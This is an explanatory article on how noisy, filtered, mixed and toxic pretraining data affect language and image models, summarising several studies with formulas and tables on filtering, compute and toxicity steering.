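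Suppose a team has 1 billion tokens of web text and half of the documents are damaged in this way. The fitted law predicts a loss of 3.95, which is also what the researchers measured. The team has three options:

- Repairing every damaged document would lower the loss to 3.83.
- Collecting more text of the same mixed quality would lower it to 3.83 at about 2 billion tokens, which also doubles the cost of training.
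- Deleting the damaged documents would leave 500 million clean tokens and a loss of 3.95, the same as before, at half the cost of training.

The damaged documents were therefore nearly worthless for language modelling, but damaged sentence pairs were useful for translation. Training on two million pairs, half of them damaged, gave a loss of 1.47, compared with 1.57 for one million clean pairs.

Only the translation result suggests that models tolerate noise better than theory predicts. Subramanyam and colleagues draw that conclusion from both results because both values of γ are below 1, but the theory concerns the effective amount of data, so its prediction should be compared with γ/β. For language modelling, γ/β is about 1, the theoretical value for ordinary measurement noise.

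A single quality score also doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. A corpus in which 20% of documents contain random tokens and one in which 20% repeat the same myth would both have Q = 0.8, but only the second teaches a false answer. Q doesn't measure where the errors are, either. If they are all about one vaccine, the average loss will hardly change, but the model's answers about that vaccine could be mostly wrong. The researchers propose a broader version of Q that combines noise, missing topics, repetition and synthetic text, but a narrow, accurate corpus could then have the same Q as a broad, careless one.

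### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how much this repetition hurts training, using CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. From a pool of 128 million pairs, they selected the 10% whose captions best matched the pictures, as scored by an existing model. The makers of the popular LAION dataset had filtered their data the same way.

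After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered pairs was on average 7.5 percentage points more accurate over 18 tasks than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. The unfiltered model overtook it after about 450 million examples. By then, the filtered model had trained on each of its pairs about 35 times.

To predict such crossovers, Goyal and colleagues describe a model's error after n examples as

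error = a × n^b + d,

where a and d are constants and b is negative. The further b is from zero, the more the model learns from each example. They assume that repetition weakens b, so that after k repetitions it becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. The best tenth of the pool, by a similar quality score, started at b = −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at −0.10. After four passes, however, the best tenth taught the model less than a first pass through the fourth-best would have. On ImageNet, the best choice was to keep 10% of the pool for up to 100 million training examples, 20% for up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

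Language models show the same trend, at a rate that depends on the corpus. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found that the best share to keep grew with compute C as C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC and C^0.14 for a version of RefinedWeb. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the best share by 1.8 and 1.4 respectively. For a training run of 10²³ arithmetic operations, they predict that it is best to keep the top 30% of Nemotron-CC and the top 10% of the RefinedWeb version.

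Mohri and colleagues tested whether models trained for long enough do better without filtering. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared it with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the full sample gave a lower loss than every filtered version after enough training. For a model with 15 million parameters, the full sample never overtook most of the filtered versions.

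Models needed more passes through larger unfiltered samples before they beat models trained on the filtered versions. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion to beat the version filtered with RefinedWeb's rules. From such results, Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens would beat the filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Filtering therefore still helps at the amounts of compute used today. The estimate extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times as large as any they tested, and it does not cover the much stricter DCLM-Baseline filter.

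### Junk that a model can recognize

Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to their sample to see how much bad text a model can tolerate. Strings of random letters did little harm to large enough models. Extra web pages with their words in random order even helped after long training, probably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence.

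The shuffled pages stopped helping only at the first token of a document, where a model cannot yet tell whether the page is shuffled. After a few words it can tell, and it can then keep what it learned from shuffled pages separate from its predictions for normal ones. Average loss may also understate the damage, since it would barely change if a model failed to learn rare facts like those that junk biographies displaced in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

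False statements usually contain nothing that marks them as false. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size would learn the wrong capital if it were trained on enough sentences naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. They argue that such text is uncommon, based on a small check of Common Crawl. They searched for pages with keywords matching questions from four MMLU subjects, and a language model judged whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

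| Subject | Supporting pages (average) | Contradicting pages (average) | Contradicting share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

The correct answer has a large majority on these subjects before any filtering. But the researchers used textbook questions, chosen partly for their rare keywords. Correct answers would probably be less common for popular myths and disputed events.

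Mohri and colleagues also derive when a filter improves an answer, assuming that a large, well-trained model matches frequencies. If the correct answer's share of the relevant examples is P, and the filter keeps a fraction t of the correct examples and f of the wrong ones, the new share is

P / (P + (1 − P) × f/t).

Suppose 60% of the pages on a question are correct. A filter that keeps 10% of the correct pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 75%. If the filter instead keeps 20% of the wrong pages because they are better written, the correct share falls to 43%, and if the wrong pages all give the same false answer, that answer becomes the most common one. A filter that removes both kinds at the same rate leaves the correct share at 60%, but it may still delete every page that mentions a rare fact.

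### Mixing image sources and adding toxic text

Adding more sources does not always improve a dataset. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of captioned pictures, including Wikipedia images, Reddit posts and stock photographs. They measured robustness, which is how well a model's accuracy holds up on pictures unlike those it trained on. Combining collections diluted the robustness that came from the best single one, so a broader mixture can resemble an average of its sources more than a combination of their strengths. The same dilution appeared in a simplified mathematical model.

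Another simple rule is to remove harmful text before training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested adding it instead in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and varied how many posts they added from the message board 4chan, up to 25% of the data, while keeping the amount of clean text the same.

The researchers expected training on toxic text to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share directions in its activations with unrelated ones. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, the representation of a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as the pattern became more common. Results from the larger models were consistent with this expectation. Probes for toxicity were about one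 percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan posts, and more of its attention heads gave very accurate probes.

This should make toxicity easier to remove by steering, which shifts the activations of selected attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table shows average toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

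| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. With stronger steering, it was still less toxic on ToxiGen, but on the other set the two models had similar toxicity and loss. Two common kinds of fine-tuning also reduced toxicity more in models trained on some 4chan posts. Steering became less effective when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

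Li, Chen and colleagues studied only toxicity, and there are good reasons not to expect the same result for factual errors. Toxic posts share a vocabulary and tone, so a model can learn one general concept from them and developers can suppress it. A wrong date, however, looks exactly like a correct one. Each false statement also makes a particular wrong answer more probable, and suppressing a general concept would not supply the correct one.

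The result might also apply to false claims that share recognizable features, such as conspiracy theories written in a typical style, if the corpus also contains plenty of correct text on the same questions. Models can develop an internal distinction between true and false statements when false claims tend to appear together, and more examples might sharpen it. Nobody has shown that deliberately adding false text makes a model more accurate in this way. If many sources repeat a false claim in ordinary prose, adding more text that repeats it would more likely strengthen the error.
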